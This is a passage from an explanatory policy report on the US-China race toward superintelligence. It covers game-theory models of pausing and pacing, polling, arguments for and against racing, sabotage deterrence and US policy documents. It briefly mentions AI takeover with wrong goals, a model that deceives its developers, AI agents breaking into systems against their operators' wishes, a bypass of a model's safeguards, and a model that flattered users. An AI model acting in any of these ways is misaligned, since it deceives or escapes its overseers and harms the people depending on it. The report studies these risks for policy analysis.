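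The row with a lead shows that a gap between the states can make restraint easier or harder. If C is 3, the frontrunner pauses, but the laggard keeps going and tries to overtake. Two equal states with the same C could both have paused if they trusted each other. If C is 5, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard does best to pause too.

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formula one state always wins, and a higher σ only makes the winner harder to predict. σ is the inverse of decisiveness in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. Roussel and colleagues' finding that uncertainty favours a pause is therefore about luck in the race, not doubts that the technology will work. Their model also assumes that a joint pause ends with one of the states building superintelligence safely. It leaves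 out the possibility that safety research fails, in which case both states would have to keep waiting or take the risk.

### Where the 15 per cent comes from

Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers, whose median estimate of the risk of human extinction is often about 5 per cent. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. Respondents to an older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 per cent. The 15 per cent is a judgement somewhere between these figures, not a survey result.

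The model uses the extra risk that comes from racing instead of pausing, but the surveys asked researchers how advanced AI would turn out. Some of the danger they had in mind might remain after a pause. This difference matters because the model's result depends heavily on the risk. In the simple example, a risk of 5 per cent would move the dividing line between the two games from 2.33 to 9, while a risk of 30 per cent would move it to 0.67.

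The players' choices depend on how much harm they think losing control would do, and Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived harm is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which more than 30,000 people signed, and a statement on the risk of extinction signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. President Biden then ordered developers to share safety test results, 28 countries signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI at Bletchley Park, and several set up institutes to study AI safety.

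Most of this happened in 2023 and 2024, and some of it did not last. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The evidence shows that concern rose quickly for a time and that governments responded to it. It doesn't show that any leader came to see losing control as several times worse than losing to a rival, which the model requires. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language account by the same team, treats whether the conditions for a pause exist today as a separate question.

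### Voters and leaders

Roussel and colleagues also rely on opinion polls, including one by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely. Two of the paper's seven co-authors are affiliated with the institute. In its poll, 64 per cent of American adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe, and only 5 per cent wanted development to go as quickly as possible.

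Pollsters with no such campaign have found similar views. In late September 2026, the communications firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 per cent opposed companies building it, and 61 per cent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development as a whole, not stop it.

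Recent polls show little sign that concern is still rising. In February 2026, 63 per cent of Americans said that AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a figure of 64 per cent from a poll in late September, after the break-in at Hugging Face. The two polls used different wording and samples, which could hide a modest change but not a dramatic one.

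Poll answers are less stable when the question mentions a rival. In a Fox News poll in December 2025, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to rapid development that would keep the country ahead of others such as China (Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* put the choice to voters in April 2026, and a majority chose stricter rules. But in a Politico poll that September, respondents were split over whether to slow down and potentially fall behind, even though 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

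These answers don't show whether voters see the competition as a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. In either case, a voter would favor a joint pause but refuse to pause alone while a rival kept racing. The two views differ on whether the United States should hold back if it knew China was doing so, and a pollster would have to ask about that case directly.

Public opinion is a poor guide to what leaders believe. About 8 in 10 American adults call it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half say the same of competing with China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Trump has nevertheless resisted slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Only 31 per cent approved of his handling of AI in the September poll. Voters could punish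 a president at elections for racing, but Roussel and colleagues themselves warn that electoral incentives may conflict with a country's long-term interest. The polls also cover only Americans, while a trust dilemma depends on the beliefs of two governments.

### Moving at the speed of safety

Developers can slow down instead of pausing or racing. In September 2026 Amodei called for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can keep up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon supported the idea. Fudenberg and Koh examine whether two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them.

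Each company can set its speed at any moment, from 0 to a maximum of 1. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while the more advanced company is at or below the threshold. While that company is beyond it, a disaster can strike at any time and end both companies' profits, and the risk may grow with its distance beyond the threshold. If the company stops, its existing systems remain unsafe until the threshold catches up.

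A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In one, both companies always race. In the other, companies that are level at the threshold move forward at the speed of safety. The result depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race away from the threshold:

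- Below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing is an equilibrium. Joint pacing would cost the companies more growth than the reduction in risk is worth, so either would break away.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both companies generally prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone.
- Above (1 − g)α, only pacing is an equilibrium. A company in the lead would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that always raced.

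The middle region is a continuous version of the trust dilemma. The boundaries also show why faster safety research favours pacing. Suppose α is 2, β is 1, and the hazard is a constant 0.3 whenever a company is past the threshold.

| Speed of safety, g | Lower boundary | Upper boundary | What is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Only racing |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Only pacing |

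A company that keeps pace with safety gives up half its growth if safety advances at half the maximum speed, but only a tenth if safety advances at 0.9 of that speed. Faster safety research can also make racing less dangerous, because companies then move past the threshold more slowly, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that the saving in growth matters at least as much. Still, if the risk rises in proportion to the distance past the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the companies can.

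This is consistent with Stafford and colleagues' finding that a safety improvement can backfire, because they studied a different kind of improvement. An advance that lowers the hazard of being ahead of safety favours racing in this model too, while research that moves the threshold faster favours pacing. A laboratory's new method may well do some of both.

Patience also favours pacing when the risk grows as safety falls further behind, because the worst dangers of a race come later. But if safety is already far behind, companies would lose so much by waiting for it to catch up that they keep racing, even in the equilibrium where they would have paced from an earlier point.

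How much hidden progress weakens restraint depends on how long a new model stays inside the company before release. If safety advances at half the maximum speed of AI development and the delay is six months, a cheater can gain a lasting lead worth three months of full-speed work. Pacing fails at any delay when the hazard is low and survives any delay when the hazard is high. In between, it survives only if the delay is short enough. Outside evaluators who work inside a company, as METR has begun to do, could shorten the actual delay.

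The players in the model are profit-seeking firms, and Fudenberg and Koh say only that their results "might also apply" to the United States and China. Some differences between states and firms could make restraint easier. A disaster would harm a state in more ways than lost profits. And the more a rivalry is about relative strength alone, the closer β is to α and the lower the first boundary is. States in such a rivalry gain almost nothing if both advance, so even a small risk makes joint pacing stable, though racing remains stable too.

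Other differences make restraint harder for states than for companies. A state can hide a military programme for longer than a company can profitably keep a product from its customers. In the pacing equilibrium, a leader at the threshold advances only as fast as safety improves, while the follower catches up at full speed. A company in the lead would lose some profit this way, but the United States would have to let China catch up and trust it to slow down afterwards.

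## The argument for staying ahead, and the objections to it

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the United States to compete fiercely to stay in front, partly because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". Late in the race, he argued, it could "cash in" some of that lead by putting extra work into safety. It could also use its strength to set the terms of an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues quote the passage and reject the plan. It is still a serious case for racing because it starts from the danger of losing control, so a government that wanted controllable AI above all else could accept it and speed up.

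Dario Amodei wrote later that year that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, who heads Meta, stressed the importance of speeding up American innovation and slowing geopolitical rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out four assumptions behind such views before arguing against them. With Aschenbrenner's point about spending the lead, the argument has five premises:

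1. Developers can build AGI, or something similarly powerful, soon.
2. The first state to control it gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to dominate every other state.
3. A state's security depends on who gets that advantage, and a hostile or careless state would be a disastrous winner.
4. A rival is racing or soon will be.
5. A careful state in the lead can slow down when it needs to and still finish first.

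Therefore a careful state should get ahead and stay ahead.

Supporters add that slowing down may do little for safety. They argue that researchers learn most about control from capable systems, which they can study and use as assistants, so a slower race would also postpone safety research. This is partly right, but it supports slowing down late, once such systems exist, and gives little reason to hurry towards them.

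### Spending the lead

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects essays commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Its contributors disagree about much of this argument. One of them, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, expects other states to stay close behind the United States, held back mainly by a shortage of computing power.

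If the American lead is six months, OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 would use up about a thirteenth of it. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra could have caused a delay of at most seven weeks, which would use up a little over a quarter. A six-month lead is therefore long enough for precautions of the size OpenAI has taken so far, but not for a problem that takes two years to solve, and nobody knows how long it would take to make superintelligence controllable.

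Aschenbrenner wanted to use the lead during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems improve AI faster and faster. If these systems made research ten times as fast, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at the old rate. But new dangers would also arrive ten times as fast, and any checks that people had to do themselves would take as long as before.

Even when a country has a lead, one of its companies cannot easily slow down alone. If OpenAI stopped for six months while Google and Anthropic carried on, the United States would stay ahead of China, but OpenAI would fall behind its American competitors. To avoid that, it would need either an agreement with them or a government that made all of them slow down.

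Some evidence suggests that a leader would not choose to use much of its lead for safety work. Brundage notes that companies sometimes held back finished models for many months in about 2023, but by 2025 their safety reports described outside testing that lasted days or weeks. SecureBio's 22 days with GPT-6.2 Astra fits that pattern. Brundage accepts that better procedures explain part of the change, but argues that if they explained all of it, companies would fix more of the known faults before release. He cites a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users too much. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also reserve the right to relax their safeguards if competitors do.

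The government would have to care about safety too. Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people intend. In early 2025 its cost-cutting office targeted all probationary federal employees for dismissal, including most of the staff who worked on AI. OpenAI's delays in 2026 show that a company will voluntarily give up some time, at least after a serious incident. The plan requires a government to give up much more time, when it believes it is closest to the prize.

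A rival could also steal the leader's model. A 2024 RAND study found that the leading companies were years away from reliably keeping out skilled state attackers. A hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI in 2023, and Brundage observes that when Anthropic announced stronger protection in May 2025, it claimed only that it could stop sophisticated non-state attackers. If China stole an American model during a safety pause, it could overtake the United States by continuing to work on the model while the Americans tested it. Better security is the obvious remedy and would be worth having even without a race, but it also uses up some of the lead because strict security slows researchers down.

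Finally, Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner seemed to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war with China. After that, it would have to intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety rules, or else disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, expects China to respond by racing. In *The Hopium Wars* he calls the result a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either builds AGI, because developers are closer to building it than to controlling it. That conclusion assumes that nobody solves the problem of control in time, and Aschenbrenner would use the lead to work on that problem. Tegmark's prediction that China would race is harder to answer. If an American sprint makes China sprint too, the American lead may end up no larger, and both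 countries will have taken fewer precautions.

China might also let the United States go first. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, suggests in the same volume that Beijing could prefer to be a "fast follower", obtaining the results through espionage and then putting them to better use. That would make war less likely, but the American lead would not have kept the technology out of China's hands.

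### Whether winning would be decisive

The case for a lasting advantage is that a lead in AI compounds, because better AI helps its owner build still better AI and advance in other fields. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that laggards might then find it practically impossible to catch up while the growth continues.

If two states' capabilities grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant. If both double every three months and one state is six months ahead, that state is four times as capable today and will still be four times as capable in ten years. Its lead is decisive only if a fourfold edge is enough to win a war, or if its better AI also lets its capability grow faster than its rival's.

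Katzke and Futerman give two conditions for a decisive military advantage. The gain in capability must be sudden, because a gradual one gives other states time to build their own systems or to interfere. It must also undermine nuclear deterrence, because a state that can still destroy its attacker's cities isn't at the attacker's mercy.

James Fearon doubts that AI can meet the second condition. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker has to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at nearly the same time. If this took 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance of all of them working would be only 37 per cent. Real plans have backups, so this example understates the attacker's chances, but nobody could rehearse such an attack, and Fearon does not see how even a very advanced AI could reliably estimate its chance of success. The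 defender can also make the attack harder by using decoys or disconnecting its command systems from outside networks.

A perfect missile defence would not make the attacker safe either, because nuclear bombs can be delivered in other ways. A frightened nuclear power could smuggle in small bombs, much as criminals smuggle large quantities of drugs across guarded borders. Russia has already worked on a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

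Fearon's best example is North Korea. It has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He argues that a country could not conquer a rival with a well-protected nuclear force even if AI made the country vastly richer than that rival. He compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match that the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. In such a conflict, how much a state cares about the outcome matters at least as much as its strength.

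This security does not extend to countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally, and Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize territory in some places. He mentions a possible Chinese attempt to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He also sets aside the possibility that an AI could control the minds of leaders and generals, because nuclear weapons would then be among the smaller problems. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that become a threat by themselves.

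Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. People could not have imagined viruses before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. They suggest that asking whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. The comparison weakens confidence in any answer, including the claim that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage. Fearon's engineering arguments are at least specific enough to check, and they make that claim look doubtful for AI that people can now describe.

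Even so, as Mueller notes, a government that wrongly feared a disarming first strike might attack to prevent it.

### A race that defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept the main premises of those who favor racing, which are that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that anyone who accepts these premises has good reason not to race, because the winner would have to overcome three dangers.

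The first is war. A nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent permanently might judge a limited strike on data centres or chip factories less dangerous than waiting. An American project could avoid that risk only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought they could win. Rivals that do not understand the stakes have no reason to race. A project of this size could hardly be kept secret. And if rivals think they can win, the race is close and the United States may lose it.

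Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a rival would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a cyberattack might not stop a project, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over activity that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. An attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly in an intelligence explosion. A race would also make any crisis over Taiwan more dangerous.

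The second danger is loss of control. If a system could defeat the armed forces of a superpower, it could also defeat those of the state that built it. Katzke and Futerman's first condition for a decisive advantage is that the system's capabilities grow extremely fast, which is when its developers are most likely to lose control of it.

The third danger remains even if the AI can be controlled. Whoever commands it would have the same overwhelming power at home as abroad. Katzke and Futerman think this would probably end the liberal democracy that the United States was supposed to be defending in the race. Fearon similarly says that no system of accountability would be secure enough to trust even one's own government with an AI that had godlike powers.

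This is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner, who accepts the premise about military dominance, but it is weaker against someone who expects a useful advantage rather than a decisive one. A lead might help the United States defend Taiwan without threatening China's nuclear forces, and so without giving Beijing a reason to strike first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not count a contest for such a limited advantage as an AGI race, because it has no finish line and the loser may catch up. Their definition is reasonable, but it leaves out a goal that many officials probably have. A state with that goal also has less reason to skip tests, since a short delay would not decide its future.

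Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing even for states that look likely to win. They list five catastrophic risks: a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, misuse of obedient AI, preventive war, a chain of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. These risks rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the rest. If, for illustration, each risk had a 5 per cent chance of happening and all were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 23 per cent. Some of this risk would remain without a race, so the case against racing depends on how much the race adds.

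They also dispute the premise that a rival is racing. Racing may be justified if the rival is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible, and a state's own decision affects what its rival does. Rendall and colleagues take the argument further in an October 2026 paper, warning that the United States could provoke the race it fears and then lose it. They recommend that states share methods for keeping AI under control, since no state gains when a rival loses control of its systems. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about the code locks on nuclear weapons. An AI safety method may be harder to share if it also makes models more capable.

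### Whether speed could calm a rivalry

The political scientist Sarah Kreps defends speed mainly as a way to shorten the period before AGI arrives, rather than as a way to win. She thinks this period is the most dangerous time, when each government has to guess what the other can do. From 1945 to 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other, and they went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Once AGI arrives, it might help leaders predict how a rival would interpret sanctions or a blockade, so that fewer crises grow out of misunderstandings.

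Her argument depends on how much a race would raise the yearly risk of catastrophe. In an invented example, uncertainty carries a 2 per cent risk each year, so 20 years of it carries a risk of about 33 per cent. A race that cut the period to five years would be safer only if it kept the yearly risk below about 8 per cent, roughly four times the original rate.

Brundage expects racing to greatly increase the danger. He fears four kinds of crisis: a war that automated systems escalate before people can intervene, an attack to stop a rival's progress, a catastrophic biological or cyber attack, and loss of control. The Cold War became somewhat stable only after years of diplomacy and new strategic ideas, but AI could change the military situation within weeks or months. He also predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more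 cheaply than people. Kreps estimated that full AGI would take 15 to 30 years. Estimates have since moved towards Brundage's, so the period of uncertainty may be short whether or not states try to hurry.

Kreps's argument also assumes that governments can see their rivals' test results and computing power use. She admits that a state that reveals this information while its rival hides it may be at a disadvantage. Racing encourages secrecy, so a fast race could leave each side guessing about a technology that was changing more quickly. Her best evidence concerns the danger of uncertainty, which greater openness would reduce however fast the technology develops.

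### Threatening to sabotage a rival

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed to prevent a race to superintelligence by making it impossible to win. They worried that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. As Delaney summarises their reasoning in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, great powers will fear for their survival if a rival builds superintelligence alone, so they will stop it by force, with cyberattacks on its data centres or even physical strikes on its computers and power supply. A state that expects this has little to gain from trying to build superintelligence alone.

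The proposal borrows from nuclear deterrence, in which a state that attacks can expect to be destroyed in return. But nuclear retaliation follows an attack, whereas sabotage has to stop a project before it succeeds, so the saboteur has to know about the project in time.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that intelligence agencies could be reliable enough, and sees no clear threshold at which a state should attack. If one large AI project in 20 were a real bid for superintelligence, and an agency judged each project correctly nine times out of ten, about two thirds of its alarms would be false. But a state that waited for firmer evidence might wait too long. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of an intelligence explosion have arguably begun, since AI agents already do much of the engineering at AI companies.

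Escalation is the other main objection. Mazarr thinks the threat lacks credibility and could be destabilising. China and the United States can each destroy the other's cities, so a strike on a data centre might start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent. Covert sabotage is safer, but it may not do enough damage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some promise in carefully designed deterrence, but add that it would probably work only for a time.

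Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, and that their theory already describes the leading AI powers' position. If so, refusing to discuss sabotage would not make it less likely. They want states to make the steps of escalation clear in advance, beginning with espionage and covert sabotage, and to build large data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. These measures would make an attack less deadly, but they would not help an attacker identify which project to hit, and a state that suffers a covert attack may still mistake it for an ordinary failure and try again.

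Defences could also undermine the arrangement. Mueller considers how a state could protect its AI industry against preventive attack by hiding or hardening important sites and by keeping spare capacity, including in allied countries. Each measure makes sabotage less likely to succeed. Under the proposal by Hendrycks and his co-authors, a state that made its data centres invulnerable would remove the main obstacle to a bid for dominance.

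### Riding it out

Mueller later turned that kind of protection into a broader strategy with David Frelinger, also of RAND. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter a rival's rapidly changing AI weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. The aim is to avoid a strategic disaster however the technology develops, and to keep as many options open as possible.

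The strategy draws on developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry. By 1990 the Americans and the Soviets had agreed to give priority to "highly survivable systems", meaning weapons that an enemy could not reliably destroy in a first strike. A state that can survive a surprise attack has less reason to attack out of fear. By the same logic, if the United States could withstand China reaching AGI first, it would have less reason to cut tests in order to prevent that.

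This approach does not depend on trusting China or knowing when AGI will arrive. A related argument, published by RAND in July 2026, is that as damaging AI incidents become more common, the ability to manage them may give a company or country a strategic advantage. Mazarr would add mutual restraint and assurances between the rivals, which require cooperation.

Resilience has drawbacks, most of which a state must accept in advance. Mueller warns that protecting only some parts of an AI industry may achieve little, because an attacker can target the remaining weak points. Duplicated facilities and tighter security also slow development. A hardened data centre can still train the system that a rival fears, so it is not quite like Jervis's fortress. China might see American hardening as preparation for a bid for superintelligence, especially if it had been counting on sabotage to stop one.

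Rideout makes most sense if Fearon is right and the winner cannot disarm its nuclear rivals. If superintelligence would give its owner complete dominance, spare data centres would not save the loser. They would not help much against an uncontrolled superintelligence either, whichever country built it.

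## What the United States says and does about speed and control

The American government has not settled on any of these strategies. Since 2024, two presidents and their officials have issued documents on AI, most of which promise both speed and control. Such promises are easy to make, so this section looks at which aim in each document has money, a deadline or an enforcer behind it.

### The documents side by side

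President Biden signed the earliest of them, national security memorandum NSM-25, in October 2024. A month later, the US-China commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like" AGI programme, a call that Rendall and colleagues quote.

The other documents come from the Trump administration. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reproduces the main sentences of the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The Department of War (2026) issued its AI strategy in January 2026. Trump signed an executive order on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and three days later he signed NSPM-11, the White House memorandum on military and intelligence AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump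 and six companies signed on 29 September.

| Document | On speed | On control | Money, deadline or enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSM-25, October 2024 | "Advancing the United States' Leadership" (from its title) | "Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness" of AI (also from its title) | None now, because Trump rescinded it in June 2026 |
| Commission's recommendation, November 2024 | "racing to and acquiring" AGI | Nothing | None, because the commission only advises |
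| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | "This Action Plan is America's roadmap to win the race." | "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs" (a heading) | None of its own for either aim |
| Military AI strategy, January 2026 | "speed wins" | "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" | Speed has all three |
| Executive order, 2 June 2026 | "the best and most secure technology is deployed rapidly" | Early government access to some models "for a period of up to 30 days" | Control has a deadline for designing the scheme, but companies may decline to join |
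| NSPM-11, 5 June 2026 | The newest models for national security staff "without delay" | AI must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" | Both have deadlines; research on control depends on future budgets |
| Accord, 29 September 2026 | Nothing in the commitments | "four layers of controls and auditing" | Control has deadlines, but no legal enforcer |

The repeal of NSM-25 changed less than the White House's criticism of it suggests. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (White House, 2026) complained that NSM-25 had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". Biden had told the government's AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The consultancy EY notes that the institute's successor signed voluntary agreements with several leading developers in May 2026 for the same kind of early access.

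The Action Plan contains 103 recommendations, and agencies have responded with measures including model evaluations, new standards and grants. Just Security reports that some AI safety advocates gave the plan qualified support. They had some reason to, since a government that wants to win can still fund research on control.

The military strategy leaves much less room for control. In it, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, orders that the latest commercial models reach the forces within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary purchasing criterion. Seven flagship projects must produce a first demonstration within six months and report to senior officials every month. A central office ranks a longer list of projects by "speed and impact". The money comes from existing AI programmes, the large tax and spending law of 2025 and a special reserve.

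Hegseth also created a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. His list of blockers includes testing and certification. In a speech reported by Air University, he said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks" and added, "we are blowing up these barriers." Commanders must measure how quickly they deploy AI, but the strategy contains no matching measure of how reliably the AI follows orders.

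"Imperfect alignment" probably means AI that does not quite do what people intend. If so, Hegseth's statement is the clearest official one that falling behind is more dangerous than weak control. The argument about rivalry depends on governments believing this. The phrase could also mean that offices in a large bureaucracy have not all agreed, in which case Hegseth was only telling them not to wait for one another. On either reading, he offers no evidence for ranking the dangers this way.

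NSPM-11 came five months later and is more balanced. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the administration of offering only "lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum goes beyond lip service on technical control, but it makes research on steerable and controllable AI "subject to the availability of appropriations", so agencies can postpone the research if Congress provides no money.

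Under the September accord, companies should monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended. An internal team and then an outside auditor check those controls, and an independent board committee receives the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the accord but called it only "a start".

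*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the White House added deadlines to the accord on 3 December. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors will therefore be hired a month before they have a common standard to audit against. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so a company that missed a deadline would risk embarrassment and Trump's displeasure, which had already cost Anthropic money.

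### The order Trump nearly did not sign

Trump planned to sign an earlier version of the June order on 21 May, with technology executives beside him, but cancelled the event hours beforehand. He told reporters that the United States was "leading China" and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). He reportedly changed his mind after David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). EY adds that both White House officials and industry had worried about the effect on innovation.

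Twelve days later Trump signed a reduced version without a ceremony. The draft would have given the government 90 days to review a new model. The final order gives it up to 30, a change that followed lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The lobbying and the talk of China's threat to the American lead seem to have shortened the review by two thirds but not eliminated it.

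The order is also narrow. It covers only models chosen by the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), using a classified test of how well they can attack or defend computer systems. A model that was poor at hacking but good at deceiving its developers could fall outside the order. For misuse, the order relies on prosecution and directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecution is Trump's "guardrail" of September, and it is harder to apply when AI agents break in against their operators' wishes, because the usual defendant intended the break-in.

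Officials had 60 days to design the voluntary scheme. They finished it in early August and kept it secret. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules", according to Fortune (2026). The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) goes further and calls the scheme "voluntary" in name only. The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement, but by August AI companies had seen the government act against one of them without a licensing law.

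### Two disputes with Anthropic

In his January strategy, Hegseth gave officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Anthropic's contract barred the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the company refused to loosen those limits. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, as the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, recounts. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk, a label it had never before given to an American firm. Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines* dates the label to March. Anthropic went to court, and the case was still going on in July.

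Anthropic wanted control over what the military could do with its models, while the Pentagon wanted control over tools it might need in a war. Rivalry between states is a real argument for giving the Pentagon that control, but a weaker one for cutting off Anthropic altogether. A government that cared only about speed would have kept using a leading developer's models for the many tasks that neither of Anthropic's limits affected.

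Parts of the government kept using Anthropic's models. Chatham House says Anthropic's engineers reportedly helped the NSA use Mythos, the company's most capable model at hacking, in cyber operations against adversaries. The Pentagon also found other suppliers, and in May it announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks. Those companies could see from the dispute that insisting on a limit could harm their business.

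The second dispute began on 12 June, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models for all users.

American export rules allow the department to inform a company that a particular export needs a licence, the Harvard Law Review explains. Officials had normally used such powers against transfers of technology, such as the sale of a machine. It was unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when a foreigner types a question and a model answers. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of the law unprecedented.

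According to Anthropic's account in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026), the government believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic answered that the method was narrow and that other models on the market carried the same risk. On 26 June the government let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for them, Tech Policy Press reports. He lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

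R Street calls the June letter "the mandatory preclearance regime that order disclaimed", referring to an order Trump had signed only ten days earlier. Some observers suspected a grudge against Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who had briefly advised the administration on AI, wondered whether the White House was using the law as a weapon against the company. Their feud makes this plausible. But later in June OpenAI, which had no comparable feud with the White House, also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request. The two cases together suggest that security concerns were at least part of the government's motive.

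The June letter kept a powerful model from the public for 19 days, longer than OpenAI's two-week pause in August. But Anthropic could keep building its next model during that time, and Chatham House points out that restrictions just before release do not slow frontier development. Such restrictions can also weaken defence, because foreign security teams had been using Mythos to find security flaws in their own systems. The European Union negotiated for weeks to get access and lost it within days.

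### Chips and codes

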